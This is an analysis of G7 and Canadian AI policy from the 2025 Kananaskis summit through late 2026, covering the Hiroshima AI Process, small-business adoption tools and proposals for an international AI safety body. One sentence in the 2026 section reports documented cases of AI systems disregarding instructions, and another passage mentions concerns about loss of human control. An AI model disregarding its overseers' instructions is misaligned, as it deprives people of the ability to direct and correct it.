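The G7 leaders agreed on six joint statements at Kananaskis, including one on AI, according to the chair's summary published by the Prime Minister of Canada. In the Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity, dated 17 June 2025, they made promises about public services, small firms, energy and developing countries.

Canada launched the GovAI Grand Challenge to find ways around the obstacles that slow governments' use of AI in public services, and offered to host a series of "Rapid Solution Labs" to work on them. A new G7 AI Network of government experts would support the challenge, plan how to expand successful projects and compile a catalogue of open-source tools for members to share. G7 leaders also asked ministers to explore investments in public-sector AI, including large language models.

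The leaders' most detailed plan, attached as an annex, was the AI Adoption Roadmap for small and medium-sized firms. Governments would keep funding adoption programs and help firms get computing power. They would also publish a blueprint with case studies and policy options, and expand exchanges that connect students and skilled workers with businesses. The commitments are loose. For example, the blueprint would offer recommendations that "governments can choose to implement".

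The leaders acknowledged that AI would put growing pressure on power grids and told ministers to deliver a work plan on energy before the end of the year. They promised developing countries help with infrastructure, locally led projects and university partnerships. Most of this help would go through existing programs, and the leaders did not name a sum.

The statement and its annex mention the Hiroshima AI Process five times. The leaders promised tools to build business and consumer trust, in part by "leveraging the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process", and repeated the idea in the annex. They listed the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group among the programs for developing countries. They also promised to consult companies and others on the problems of deploying AI, in line with the process, and to "raise awareness" of the Reporting Framework.

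The G7 wrote the 2023 Hiroshima AI Process texts for developers of the most advanced systems. At the 2025 Kananaskis summit, the leaders used the process to reassure the customers of small firms. They referred to the existing code and its monitoring scheme but did not ask developers to do anything new.

### What the ministers delivered in Montréal

The G7 digital ministers met in Montréal on 8 and 9 December. In their declaration (G7, 2025), they recognized the Reporting Framework's role in "facilitating user trust" and noted "the interest in its continued uptake". They encouraged the OECD "to explore opportunities to facilitate participation" by publishing guidance to help people understand the reports. No government promised to recruit companies, and the ministers set no target for the number of reports.

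At the same meeting, Canada launched the SME (small and medium-sized enterprise) AI Adoption Blueprint, a collection of practical uses of AI from different industries. The leaders had promised a "common blueprint", but ISED lists the document among the resources that Canada's presidency prepared, and the ministers jointly issued only a short statement about it. The Blueprint therefore seems to be Canadian work that the other members welcomed, rather than a policy they negotiated line by line.

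A second Canadian document did more to carry the 2023 principles forward. ISED's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* is for deployers, meaning firms that use an AI system in their business. It draws on a G7 online workshop in July 2025 and a follow-up survey, which together attracted more than 260 participants from 26 countries. Participants most often had trouble with managing risks throughout a system's life (Principle 1), watching for problems after release (Principle 2) and using technical standards (Principle 10).

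Principle 1 calls on developers to test their systems by methods such as red-teaming, which a retailer that wants a customer service chatbot, for example, can rarely do. The toolkit advises the retailer to consider what could go wrong and whether AI suits the job and, if the risk is high, to buy from a trusted supplier that has already tested the system and provides instructions.

Under Principle 2, the retailer should keep checking the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot regularly gives false information, or if customers can use it for other purposes, the retailer may need the developer's help to fix it. Under Principle 10, the retailer should favour vendors whose products meet recognized AI standards. ISED also refers firms to resources such as Ottawa's list of pre-qualified AI suppliers, the OECD's database of AI incidents, and the company reports published under the Reporting Framework.

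This is sensible advice for a business with no AI specialists, but it works only if the developer has done the testing that the G7 Code of Conduct recommends. A small firm has few ways to check this, such as reading the developer's unverified report under the Reporting Framework, if there is one. The toolkit also has no comparable steps for the other eight principles, including the one on personal data, which matters to any retailer with customer records.

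Canada and its partners had kept many of their Kananaskis promises by the end of the Montréal meeting. A different group of ministers agreed on the energy plan in Toronto on 30 and 31 October, according to Kirton (2025) in *G7 AI Governance*, a paper from the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group.

| Promise at Kananaskis | Position by 9 December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Rapid solution labs | Members held a series of them |
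| G7 AI Network | Members launched it |
| Catalogue of shareable government tools | Still in development |
| Plan to expand successful government projects | Still in development |
| Investments in public-sector AI | No result in the ministers' declaration |
| Blueprint for small firms | Canada launched it |
| Toolkit for deployers | Canada published it |
| Talent exchanges | Ministers still "plan to support" them |
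| Work plan on AI and energy | Ministers agreed on it in October |

Most of the finished items are documents and meetings. The ministers did not report how many small firms had adopted AI as a result, and the government network was only starting to discuss how to measure the effect of its projects.

### The turn from safety to adoption

Six days after the leaders issued their statement, two analysts at the research institute RAND Europe criticized its omissions. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) pointed out that the G7 had pioneered voluntary guidelines for leading AI companies but barely discussed those companies' models at Kananaskis. Their concerns included the theft of model weights, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control over advanced systems. They doubted that national policies would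 be enough, because a developer can train a model in one country and deploy it in another, and the model can do damage in a third.

They wanted joint research on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities, and a shared process for company disclosures that would build on the G7 Code of Conduct. They also wanted members to exchange intelligence on AI-enabled attacks and work together on export controls. They thought no country would lose its competitive edge by doing this, because allies could adopt AI more confidently if it was secure.

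Evan Solomon, the AI minister, defended the opposite emphasis, arguing that Canada had been "over-indexing" on risk and that regulating alone was futile. The second argument is partly persuasive, since Canada is a middle-sized economy whose businesses buy much of their AI from American companies. But it doesn't rebut Shamir and Khullar's proposal, which was for cooperation among the seven G7 governments, one of the few groups in which Canada would not have to act alone.

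A better defence of Canada's choice is that the other members might have refused a safety text. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom rejected a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the European Union, the African Union and 62 countries accepted. Both then agreed to the Kananaskis statement, and Kirton describes President Trump as "fully on board". Adoption was probably an easier subject for all seven members to agree on. The public record does not show whether Canada proposed anything stronger on safety and met resistance.

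Canada was also following a wider trend. Shamir and Khullar noted that the EU had withdrawn a proposed AI liability law and that the United Kingdom had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Some safety work went on outside the G7 texts. At the time of the summit, Canada and the United Kingdom agreed on a partnership between their AI institutes.

### Counting commitments

Kirton saw the same year as a success. He argued that Canada had led the G7's work on AI since 2018 and did so again in 2025. He wrote his paper for a lunch that Amazon Web Services, which sells computing for AI, and two other groups organized alongside the Montréal meeting. His main evidence is a count of the AI commitments leaders made at each summit: 24 at Charlevoix in 2018, six at Hiroshima in 2023, 25 at Apulia in 2024 and 47 at Kananaskis.

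Researchers get these figures by numbering each passage in the summit texts that they read as a promise, and all promises count equally. "We will power AI now and into the future" is one commitment in the Kananaskis total. The Hiroshima leaders' order to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to the Guiding Principles, the G7 Code of Conduct and the Reporting Framework, is also one. A long text with overlapping parts gets a higher count under this method. The blueprint for small firms accounts for four of the Kananaskis commitments, one from the main statement and three from the annex. The total is slightly uncertain because Kirton's numbered list has 48 entries but his text gives 49 at one point.

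The Hiroshima total also stops at the May summit, so the comparison leaves out the most important results of that year, the principles and the code that leaders welcomed in October. The count measures how much leaders promised in their summit documents, not how demanding the promises were or what officials produced between summits.

Kirton's figures are more useful for tracking what leaders talked about. He counts 21 of the 24 commitments at Charlevoix as dealing with risks, compared with eight of the 47 at Kananaskis. Canada hosted both summits, and Kirton writes that the shift from risks to rewards was deliberate. Another reader might classify some passages differently, but that wouldn't explain such a large gap. Canada's admirer and its critics agree that the shift took place.

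He also reports that G7 members have kept their AI commitments at an average rate of 92 percent, compared with 78 percent for commitments on all subjects. The AI average is based on only four commitments, one each from 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023. The researchers had not yet assessed any from Kananaskis.

### Canada's position in 2026

France took over the presidency in January 2026, and the G7 digital ministers met in Paris. They welcomed the revised Reporting Framework, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. They also supported talks with the OECD and an international network of AI evaluation bodies on making risk assessments easier to compare. For Canada, as a member, this directly continued the Hiroshima AI Process. The ministers also continued the work on small firms, with a tool that lets small firms assess their readiness for AI.

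The leaders' summit at Evian that June produced less on safety. At a closed lunch on 17 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international testing forum. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that no binding commitments emerged. According to the article's headline, Canada said yes to the coalition, which would be only a statement of political support. The coalition would be a new group, separate from the Hiroshima AI Process.

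By September, warnings from AI researchers and documented cases of AI systems disregarding instructions had caused alarm in many countries. In the middle of the month, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that a global "technology stability" body would make sense, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. Solomon discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, a few days after raising it with other G20 countries. The new body would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

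These talks did not commit Canada to anything. Le Journal de Joliette reported in *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026) that nobody had yet set up or announced the board. It would go well beyond the Hiroshima code, which leaves developers to arrange their own tests and decide what to do with the results. But if it could only make recommendations, like the financial body it is modelled on, it could not stop a release. In his reported remarks, Solomon did not present the board as an extension of the Hiroshima AI Process.

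The proposal was a clear change of emphasis from 2025, though it fits Solomon's earlier argument that Canada should not regulate alone. Asked whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon said it was "advocating alongside our partners" and pointed to its planned rules for chatbots, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). But he called Canada's role "very leading" when it came to its $150 million investment in AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI.

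The G7 was also divided. During the UN General Assembly that week, 20 governments, including Canada, called for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Under the consensus rule, American opposition would keep any joint G7 text from creating the board, so Canada and its allies would have to build it with a different group of countries.

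France gathered a group of that kind for the Paris declaration on AI safety and security of 9 November. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), included six governments. A day later there were nine, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Four of the nine were G7 members: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also signed. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not, according to Scott's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

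Canada and the other signatories promised to work on a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and recognized that their laws need to specify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to have ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use.

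This position has the clearest link to the Hiroshima AI Process of any Canada took in 2026 outside G7 meetings. The signatories listed "the Hiroshima process" first among the efforts that had laid the groundwork, and they said the common framework would build on existing ones. They did not name the Reporting Framework. Several of their promises go further than the 2023 code, notably the shutdown mechanisms and "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. AIDA never became law, so Canada has no general AI law that could make such standards binding.

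The declaration has the same weakness as the code. Scott reported that it was not clear how anyone would enforce it. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* raised the same doubt in Canada. The stability board was still a proposal on 3 December. That day, Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that the world needed one very quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026).
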